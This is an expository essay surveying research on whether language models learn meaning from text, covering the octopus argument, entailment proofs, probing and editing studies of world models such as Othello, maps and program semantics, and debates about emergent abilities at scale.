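However, the umbrella program had the advantage of being told to look for a few hidden kinds of day. Nobody tells the octopus what sort of world lies behind the messages, and countless theories would fit them. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who recorded lights moving across the sky without knowing why they moved. Unlike the astronomers, the octopus cannot influence what it observes, which Guerzhoy notes may affect how fast it learns. But Kepler, too, got much of his data from observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. The astronomers chose among theories with the help of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that explain the data equally well. Guerzhoy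 suggests that the octopus could do the same.

The comparison is slightly too favourable to language models, because the astronomers already knew what a light and a night were. Guerzhoy asks students how the octopus might use the tides, which it can feel, to identify words about tides, but he describes this as possible "cheating", and a text-only model can't feel tides. He also asks whether constants such as π could play a similar role. They might for an octopus that knew some geometry, but a language model starts with random weights, so it has no prior knowledge with which to recognise π.

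Arithmetic is a better test of the idea, because Bender and Koller made a prediction about it. They argued that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and any other pure language model. Guerzhoy points out that Lee and colleagues have since taught small transformers to add whole numbers. The mistake is also relevant to Bender and Koller's reply to the objection that a model might do well if it read enough. They reply that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, over two million times the number of tokens used to train DeepSeek's larger model, and a schoolchild can add any pair with a rule that takes a few lines to state. A learner that finds the rule doesn't need to memorise the pairs. More text can therefore help even if it never covers every case, by ruling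 out theories that are simpler but wrong. This doesn't show that there is a comparably short rule for advising people about bears.

### Two islanders and millions of writers

The octopus also has unusually poor material to learn from. A and B know each other and live in similar surroundings, so they can leave most things unsaid. People who write for strangers have to say more. An encyclopedia describes coconuts, a manual explains how a lever works, and a forum may contain a long argument about why somebody's catapult broke. Bender and Koller let the octopus listen for as long as it likes, but it only gets more of the same conversation. If A and B each typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, they would need over a million years to produce as much text as went into DeepSeek's larger model, and they might still never explain how a lever works.

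In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that people have put centuries of knowledge into text and that a reader can acquire it without having encountered the things it describes. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who counts as evidence any knowledge that leads to further knowledge by a successful inference. Newton, for example, inferred his law of gravitation from Kepler's laws, which Kepler had inferred from Brahe's observations. People can also know something without remembering how they learned it, as when someone knows that lead melts at 327.5 °C but has forgotten where they read it. Gomes and Shyam ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs in kind from human access to viruses or quarks, which nobody perceives with the unaided senses. They conclude that if A and B reported on enough of their world, the octopus "just might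 know what is up."

They limit this to knowledge that one can state in sentences, which excludes knowing how to ride a bicycle. A more serious difficulty is that a physicist who learns about quarks from a book already understands words such as "small" and "inside", many of them through experience. The example shows that someone who knows many words can learn others from text, but not whether anyone could learn the first ones that way. Gomes and Shyam try to avoid this difficulty by defining knowledge as justified true belief and allowing a model's consistent answers to count as beliefs. But an answer can be true only if it already means something, and Bender and Koller deny that it means anything to the model.

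Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey of large AI models, judged that scepticism about future models' understanding "may be premature", since they knew of no definitive reason why such models could not achieve it. Other researchers had by then begun to look for proofs.

### What true assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the Java argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner is a program that can only query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is roughly what a unit test reveals. The answers are always correct, but the learner never sees the values themselves. After a finite number of queries, it must assign each expression a code. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two codes and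 a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If this works for every expression and context, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

Emulation is always possible if an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic, where 2+6 is 8 in any context. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals 2+6. The first to get a yes is "8", so the position of "8" in the order becomes the code for 2+6. The expression 5+3 gets the same code, and 5+4 gets a different one. The learner can tell exactly which expressions are equal, but nothing in its codes connects "8" with eight of anything.

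Text alone is not always enough to learn meaning when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages, based on the programming language Python, that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and a function that checks whether n is less than M. The learner has to work out when the result equals True. Suppose that M is infinite and the learner stops after trying values of n up to a million and getting a yes each time. It would have received the same answers, and produced the same codes, if M had been 1,000,001. But when n is 1,000,001, the result is True in the first language and False in the second, so the codes are wrong for one of them. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops, because some finite M would have produced the same answers up to that point.

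The proof depends on requiring the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find M with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. A person limited to the same questions would also fail in the unlimited case, so the theorem does not show a weakness specific to machines. Merrill and colleagues state that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder, partly because the meaning of a word such as "that" can depend on things outside the text. Their result refutes the idea that true assertions are always enough to learn meaning, but it leaves open whether a learner that may make occasional mistakes, as people do, could learn English from them.

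### Reading entailment from probabilities

Another theorem gives a more encouraging result for the weaker goal of learning which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "A dog barked" entails "An animal barked", but the reverse doesn't hold, since the animal might have been a fox. Philosophers who identify meaning with conceptual role would say that someone who knew all such relations knew much of what the sentences mean.

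The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that one could study meaning through the sentences that occur together. People tend not to contradict themselves or to repeat what they have just said. After "I have two cats", a writer is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat" or "I have a cat", but might well add "One is orange". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, made this precise. They assumed speakers who follow the advice of the philosopher Paul Grice to be informative and brief. Having said x, such a speaker says y with a probability that depends on two things:

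p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y))

Here w is what the speaker believes about the world, I is the information that y would add for the listener, c(y) is the cost of saying y, such as its length, and α sets how much information counts. If x entails y, then y adds no information and only its cost matters. The same is true when a speaker says y twice in a row. Dividing by the probability that the text simply ends, written $, leaves nothing but this cost in both cases. So x entails y when

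p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x$) the probability that it consists of x alone. The probability of x itself cancels out on the left, as does that of the first y on the right, so one can work with the chances of what comes next. The following numbers are invented.

| Said so far | Next sentence | Chance of that sentence | Chance that the text ends | Ratio |
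|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog barked | An animal barked | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| An animal barked | An animal barked | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| An animal barked | A dog barked | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A dog barked | A dog barked | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

"An animal barked" tells someone who has just heard that a dog barked no more than a repetition would, so the ratios in the first two rows are equal, which indicates entailment. But "A dog barked" is new information to someone who knows only that an animal barked. Its ratio of 0.3 is far above the 0.002 for a repetition, which indicates no entailment. A program could make this comparison without knowing what a dog is. Merrill and colleagues later published a correction because the ratios can also be equal when the second sentence almost contradicts the first.

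The theorem concerns an ideal model that has learned the true probability of every text. Learning these probabilities by counting sentences would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the formula to four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training text, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. Each additional word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so a hundredfold increase in text, about the difference between GPT-3 and DeepSeek's larger model, extends the method to sentences only one or two words longer. A real model therefore has to generalise from parts of sentences it has seen. In a tiny artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, a model that predicted each utterance from the previous two was better than counting whole texts at distinguishing entailed pairs from other pairs.

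Merrill and colleagues doubted that the formula would work on large models trained on natural language. It relies on the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. This seldom happens, so errors in a model's estimate of that probability barely increase its training loss.

### The formula on real models

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried it anyway, using models ranging from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2 and sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They scored each pair by taking the logarithm of the left-hand ratio minus the logarithm of the right-hand one. According to the theorem, entailed pairs should score about zero and other pairs generally higher. The scores did separate the two groups better than chance, and better than sentence length alone, but entailed pairs scored higher than the rest,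 the opposite of what the theorem predicted. On the main collections of pairs, models that were better at predicting ordinary text also separated the groups better. Only some constructions, notably sentences with "and" or "or", followed the original prediction.

The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Grice's advice suggests. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed from the five before them. If writers always avoided redundancy, at most about 1 sentence in 22,000 would have followed in this way. Between about 1 in 400 and 1 in 50 did, depending on the source. Some writers repeated a point for emphasis, like a reviewer who complained of finding a lemon in a beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up, like one who described watery, salty oysters in detail and then called them disappointing. Merrill and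 colleagues suggest that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to state, which could account for the reversal, though they cannot yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. They also acknowledge that the models may simply have estimated the probabilities wrongly.

The experiment is evidence that the probabilities of real models carry some information about entailment, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the researchers learned from the results which way to read the score. Word overlap may also have contributed to the result. An entailed sentence often repeats words from the first one, which could make it a likely continuation whatever the two sentences mean. Bender and Koller describe how BERT used such overlap as a shortcut on one of the same collections, and did worse than chance on pairs designed to defeat that shortcut.

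Text may still contain the information even though one formula fails to recover it. Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general result in 2022, without assuming that speakers avoid redundancy. They showed that one can recover a relation such as entailment from ideal probabilities if any two ways of assigning meanings that disagree about the relation also differ in how likely they make at least one text. This is a weak condition, since what sentences mean surely affects what people write. But the proof gives no method for recovering the relation, and there may be none that a computer could carry out. It also covers only relations between sentences. Two assignments could agree on every such relation and make every text equally likely while connecting the words with different things, like the two ways of labelling the days in the umbrella shop's records. A learner could not work out from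 any amount of text which assignment the writers had in mind.

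## How word patterns turn into a model of what the text describes

The simplest way to extract information about meaning from text is to count which words occur near which others. Zellig Harris observed in 1954 that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost the same surroundings, and took this as a sign that they mean the same. The British linguist J. R. Firth made a similar point in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Linguists call this idea the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings.

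### From counts to vectors

Raw counts are misleading because common words occur near everything. "The" is a more frequent neighbour of "coconut" than "palm" is, but it reveals nothing about coconuts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word w and a neighbour c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log₂ [p(w,c) / (p(w) p(c))]

Suppose a text contains 10,000 pairs of neighbouring words. "Coconut" is in 50 of them, "palm" in 100, and both together in 20. By chance, they would appear together in only 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.5 pairs. They appear together 40 times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. A language model's loss is measured in the same unit. A model that had learned these frequencies would give "coconut" a probability of 0.5% without seeing the other word in the pair and 20% after seeing "palm". When the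 answer is "coconut", seeing "palm" therefore lowers the loss by 5.3 bits.

A word's PMI values with many neighbouring words form a list of numbers, called a vector. This invented example has three neighbours, and a zero means the two words appear together no more often than expected by chance.

| | palm | ripe | hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| coconut | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| mango | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| nail | 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

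The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.93 for "coconut" and "mango" but 0.04 for "coconut" and "nail". The vectors for the two fruits are similar even if no sentence mentions both.

The psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais gave the best-known early demonstration in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997). They counted how often each of some 60,000 words occurred in each of about 30,000 encyclopedia articles, which contained 4.6 million words in all. After weighting the counts, they compressed each word's row to a vector of about 300 numbers. The compression makes the vectors of words with related patterns more similar, even if the words never appear in the same article. They tested the vectors on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from the TOEFL, an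 English test for foreign students. Choosing the option whose vector was closest gave 64.4% correct answers, almost exactly the average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. Those applicants could also hold a conversation in English, which the program could not, so a synonym test evidently measures only a small part of understanding.

Language models predict words instead of counting them, but the two methods are closely related. Word2vec, a popular program, learned word vectors by predicting neighbouring words. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that it was in effect compressing a table of PMI values, each reduced by a constant.

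### How a vector comes to depend on its sentence

One vector per word is still crude, because "palm" has the same one whether it means a tree or part of a hand. A transformer revises each token's vector to fit its context through a process called attention. The model calculates a list of numbers called a query for the current token and a key for every token so far. Multiplying the query by a key, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how relevant that token is. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information into the current token's vector:

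new vector = old vector + sum of (weight × contribution) over the tokens so far

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, one for plants and one for bodies, and that "palm" starts as (1, 1). In "The coconut fell from the palm", "coconut" might get a weight of 0.8 and contribute (2, 0). If the other words contribute nothing, "palm" becomes (2.6, 1). In "He held the coin in his palm", "held" might get a weight of 0.7 and contribute (0, 2), so "palm" becomes (1, 2.4). Real models use thousands of numbers, few of which have such clear meanings, and repeat the process in each layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own queries and keys. Training, rather than a programmer, makes a head connect "palm" with "coconut", by adjusting the parameters that produce the queries, keys and contributions until the model predicts well.

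A vector that combines information from a whole passage could represent the situation the passage describes as well as its words. Researchers began to test this in earnest around 2022, at first using worlds so small that they could know every fact about them.

### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, but a list of moves records only where each disc was placed.

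In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc had its own token. The tokens were arbitrary labels that didn't indicate that C4 is next to C5, or even that there was a board. After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model without any of the games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

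They then trained probes to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the model's internal activity. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong. Similar probes on a network with random weights got 26.2% wrong. That is still better than guessing, because even a random network passes on some information about the moves, and a probe can learn to interpret it. The difference between the two error rates is therefore the evidence that training produced a representation of the board.

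A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the model's activity partway through a calculation until the probe read one square differently, such as black instead of white, and then let the calculation continue. If the model used this representation, its moves should fit the altered board. Judged against that board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The average also fell from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce, which memorised games can't explain.

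*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model to someone who follows your board game only by hearing the moves called out, and who keeps calling out legal replies. You find that this person has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. Editing the model's activity is like moving a seed and finding that the person's next call changes to fit the new arrangement.

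Linear probes, which can only add up the model's numbers with fixed weights, had error rates of at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the model represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This is efficient because the rules are the same for both players. To translate "mine" into "black", a probe must combine it with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could then change the board state the model represented just by adding a fixed vector to its activity.

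They also traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads collect information only from every other move, so they gather just one player's moves. A probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first round of attention and 98.9% immediately after it.

More recent work has mostly strengthened these findings. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. The models' internal representations also matched closely, even when the program aligning them had no examples of which states corresponded. This makes it unlikely that the board representation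 is an artefact of one network or one probe. But the models were trained on the same lists of moves, so their agreement doesn't show that the structure they share is the complete board.

Another check asks how much of the board one could work out without simulating the game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor and compares a probe's score with both the floor and the ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

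share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Guessing each disc's colour from who placed it, and ignoring all later changes of colour, can get 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model keeps track of the changes. For "mine" and "theirs", the same method gets 81% and the probe gets 99%, which requires tracking the changes.

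### Places and dates

Othello models are not language models in the ordinary sense. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map in the Llama 2 models, which had learned from ordinary text. Earlier researchers had already recovered the rough relative positions of cities by counting how often their names occurred together. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh had done the same for Middle-earth using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, so a map made from text reflects what the text describes, whether or not the place exists.

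Gurnee and Tegmark gave language models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activity. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, the probe scored 0.911 on places it had not been trained on. Similar probes scored 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

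A probe could get a high score without any map in the model. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every place in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe, then tested it on places in that country. For each place, they measured the error as the proportion of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, so the probe had relied partly on knowing the country, but it still did much better than chance. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into degrees.

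Garg found that a probe can also succeed without a map because place names offer clues. For example, a name ending in "-shire" is probably English. The floor here comes from a program that sees only short sequences of letters in each name. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is approximate because Garg sets the ceiling at 1.

| Places | R² of probe on the largest model | R² from the name alone | Share of the gap recovered |
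|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.61 | 77% |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.46 | 75% |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.33 | 4% |

The world and US results hold up well, but the New York result does not, because the names in that set often contain boroughs and numbers, and the probe's score is within the margin of error of the floor. Garg also rechecked Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's study of whether models represent the truth of statements. A probe trained on statements comparing numbers was right about Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, compared with 49% for a program trained on the wording alone. Shared wording doesn't explain the probe's score, so the model probably represents something that true statements on both subjects have in common.

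Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama 2 uses its representation of time by fixing a single unit, whose activity tracked release dates, at different values. When they gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", changing the unit's value changed the decade the model predicted. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on space, in which researchers pushed a model's activity for a city away from the point that matched its real coordinates. The model became worse at naming the city's country.

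Later work has extended these findings to other models and methods. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) recovered dates and locations from embeddings, the vectors that some models supply as output, without access to the inner layers. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes and edits to study how a small Llama model represents "above", "below", "left" and "right" in sentences about pairs of objects.

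### What a program does

Bender and Koller argued that nobody could learn what programs do from their text alone. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a version of this claim with Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Before each program, the training text showed five grids as they were before and after it ran, but nothing in between. These examples served much the same purpose as the unit tests in the dispute about Java. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that turned the first grid in every pair into the second 92.4% of the time.

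As the model wrote each instruction, researchers used probes to predict from its internal activity where the robot would be after that instruction, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be ahead. The training text never showed these intermediate states. A linear probe averaged 63.2% accuracy across the three features, and a more powerful probe averaged 82.3%.

The model's activity might have contained only a list of the instructions so far, which a powerful probe could have learned to carry out itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, all five instructions get new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. Jin and Rinard worked out where the robot would be under the new meanings and trained new probes to read this from the same activity. A list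 of instructions would be as useful to the new probes as to the original ones.

| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, which indicates that the model's activity already contained some of the results of carrying out the true instructions. But the larger probe network still reached 76.1% accuracy with meanings the model had never encountered, so the probe itself could have computed most of what earned it 82.3% with the true ones. The experiment also does not show that the model used the information, because it changed what the probes had to learn and not the model's activity, as the Othello edits did. The best evidence that the model used it is indirect. During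 the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the proportion of correct programs.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can make almost perfect predictions without a coherent model of what it predicts. One example is a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the game, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

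They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, some continuation will be legal after only one of them, and the model should allow it only after that one.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One model, trained on the shortest routes, gave the shortest route for 97% of new trips. A probe could identify the current intersection from the model's internal activity 91% of the time. By the standards of the first Othello study, the model had a map of Manhattan. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model allowed the same continuations for both in only 10% of cases.

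When Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing 1% of the model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing 10% cut it to 8%. A model trained on random walks through the city still gave valid routes 74% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from this second model's directions had streets running in impossible directions and over the tops of others. Correct directions with the same number of random errors added gave a much more accurate map, so occasional mistakes did not cause these flaws.

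Othello also gave mixed results. The model trained on random games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games failed them. Expert games reach only a small fraction of possible positions, so rules of thumb may be enough to predict the moves. The championship dataset was also more than a hundred times smaller, so the failure could be due to the kind of games, the amount of data, or both.

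Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took the tests further by asking what a model can do with what it has learned. They trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little more to give the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

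F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The model predicted forces poorly, and the formulas that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The formula also changed from sample to sample. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time.

In the same study, Othello models that had to reproduce the board often got squares wrong without changing which moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues describe this as recovering "enough of" the board. They also gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained models to predict the labels from a few examples. They then checked whether each model gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello did so about 70% of the time, no more often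 than one without that training.

This is compatible with the editing experiments, because a representation of the board can control a model's moves even if the model doesn't draw on it when learning a new task. The labelling test is also very demanding. A model that represented the board perfectly could still fail if it also represented the order of the moves and used that instead. The failure on forces is harder to explain away, because force is a simple function of quantities that determine the orbit.

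### Why the orbit model failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the 2025 experiment represented the orbits. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The tokens didn't show which intervals were close together, so the network had to learn this from data, and learned it only roughly. Without accurate distances, it couldn't find a law that depends on distance.

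Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise in training to make it robust to its own errors. With 100 earlier positions as input, the model still did not fully learn Newton's law. Its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). It had learned Kepler's description of orbits, fitting a curve to the path so far and continuing it. With only the last two positions as input, the R² for force rose to about 0.999.

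The reason lies in what two positions allow. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)²

A model given only two points can't fit an ellipse directly, so it has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given 100 points doesn't need to do this, and fitting the ellipse gave better predictions because noise in any one position then matters less. Training on prediction therefore selected the ellipse rather than Newton's law, which is the deeper explanation. This supports part of Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the underlying reality, since the model did find a true regularity. But that regularity covers only orbits, whereas Newton's law also applies to falling objects.

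Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits than the 2025 study and relied on probes, so they did not show that their model would pass the 2025 test of learning a new task. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) gives further evidence that ordinary training can leave simple consequences unlearned. Small transformers learned to predict the next state in an artificial world where some transitions can be inferred because they are the inverses of others. They correctly predicted every transition they had seen, but at every size tested they did no better than chance on the inverses left out of training. The same model got 97% of these right when it was trained compositionally instead of only on the next state.

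### Rules of thumb or a single model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a definition that precisely distinguishes a world model from a patchwork of rules. A network uses a world model if it computes a simplified state of the world and then uses that state, which must be enough to determine the output. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner turns camera images into a position on a floor plan, and that position into instructions for its motors. Two different images taken from the same position should then lead to the same movement. With a patchwork of rules, each image might trigger its own rule, and the movements would agree only where training had made them agree. The definition also requires checks that the supposed world model isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

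The same network can use both simple rules and a model of what the text describes. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of an Othello game, their network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board still changed the network's moves then. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a similar mixture in language models solving spatial problems. Editing their spatial representations reliably changed the answers, but different kinds of problem relied on largely separate representations, which the study calls "conditional, fragmented, and weakly integrated".

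Which of the two develops seems to depend on whether rules of thumb are good enough for the training data. Random games and random walks produce so many different situations that narrow rules often fail, and limiting a model to two positions removes the data needed for curve-fitting. Ordinary text probably encourages both. The location of Paris matters to sentences about trains, weather, time zones and wars, so a single representation of it would lower the loss in many places. But people also often repeat the same statements about Paris, which a model can predict from memory.

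Probes and edits support only limited conclusions. A probe can show that a model's internal state contains certain information, but only if its score is compared with what can be predicted from the input alone. It also tests only for what researchers thought to look for, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent. The linear probes of 2022, for example, missed a representation of the board that linear probes could find using different labels. An edit shows that a representation affects the output, but the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. Neither method establishes that the representation is coherent throughout, since the Manhattan model passed the probe but still failed when it faced detours.

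In most of these experiments, researchers could also check the model's representations against a known standard, such as the rules of Othello, an atlas or Newton's law. They have no comparable standard for what a letter of condolence implies or why a joke is cruel. They can still look for representations of such things, but they must rely on human readers to judge whether the model has them right.

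## What changes when models get larger

"More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, is the best-known scientific defence of the idea that quantity can turn into quality. Anderson accepted that everything consists of particles obeying a few basic laws, but denied that knowing those laws was enough to work out how large collections of particles behave. New properties appear as systems grow, and scientists need new concepts to describe them. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does so about a tenth as often, and nobody had observed a much heavier one doing it at a measurable rate. The rate falls gradually with weight, but the heaviest molecule effectively has a fixed shape, unlike ammonia.

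The argument from scale depends on something like this happening in language models. It is usually called emergence, which means that a larger system has properties or mechanisms that its smaller versions lack. Some researchers test for it by looking for an ability that appears suddenly once models pass a certain size. Some ask whether anyone could have predicted the ability from smaller models. Others look inside the model for a new mechanism. The test closest to Anderson's concern is whether the larger system has a new level of description, meaning a few concepts that explain its behaviour without reference to its individual parts.

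A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Anderson's molecules show no jump, their falling rate is easy to extrapolate, and the same laws govern all the atoms. But the concept of shape explains much about the heavy molecules and little about ammonia.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They gathered results for several families of models. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. On exam questions in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while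 some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "palm" has different meanings in "a palm by the beach" and "the palm of her hand". GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the problem was its design, which reads text in one direction, and suggested trying a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design and did better than chance once it had 540 billion parameters.

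The model size at which an ability appears can vary. Training on written instructions made Google's models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at about 68 billion. But another group soon got a similar benefit with smaller models of a different design. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a Stanford HAI summary for general readers by Wei and Rishi Bommasani, leaves open whether anything besides scale could produce such abilities.

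### How the measure can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

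chance of a correct answer ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer this gives the following.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number wrong out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and again from 0.90 to 0.95, the loss per token roughly halves. Over these two steady steps, the share of ten-token answers that are entirely correct rises from one in nine to three in five. A model that gets half its tokens right would probably score zero on a 200-question test of such answers and appear to have no ability at all.

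Real figures fit this fairly well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If every answer had three equally hard digits, the chance of getting a single digit right would be about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The first rise came from roughly doubling the model's size and the second from making it 13 times as large, so single-digit accuracy improved less per doubling between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where the jump in whole-answer accuracy appears.

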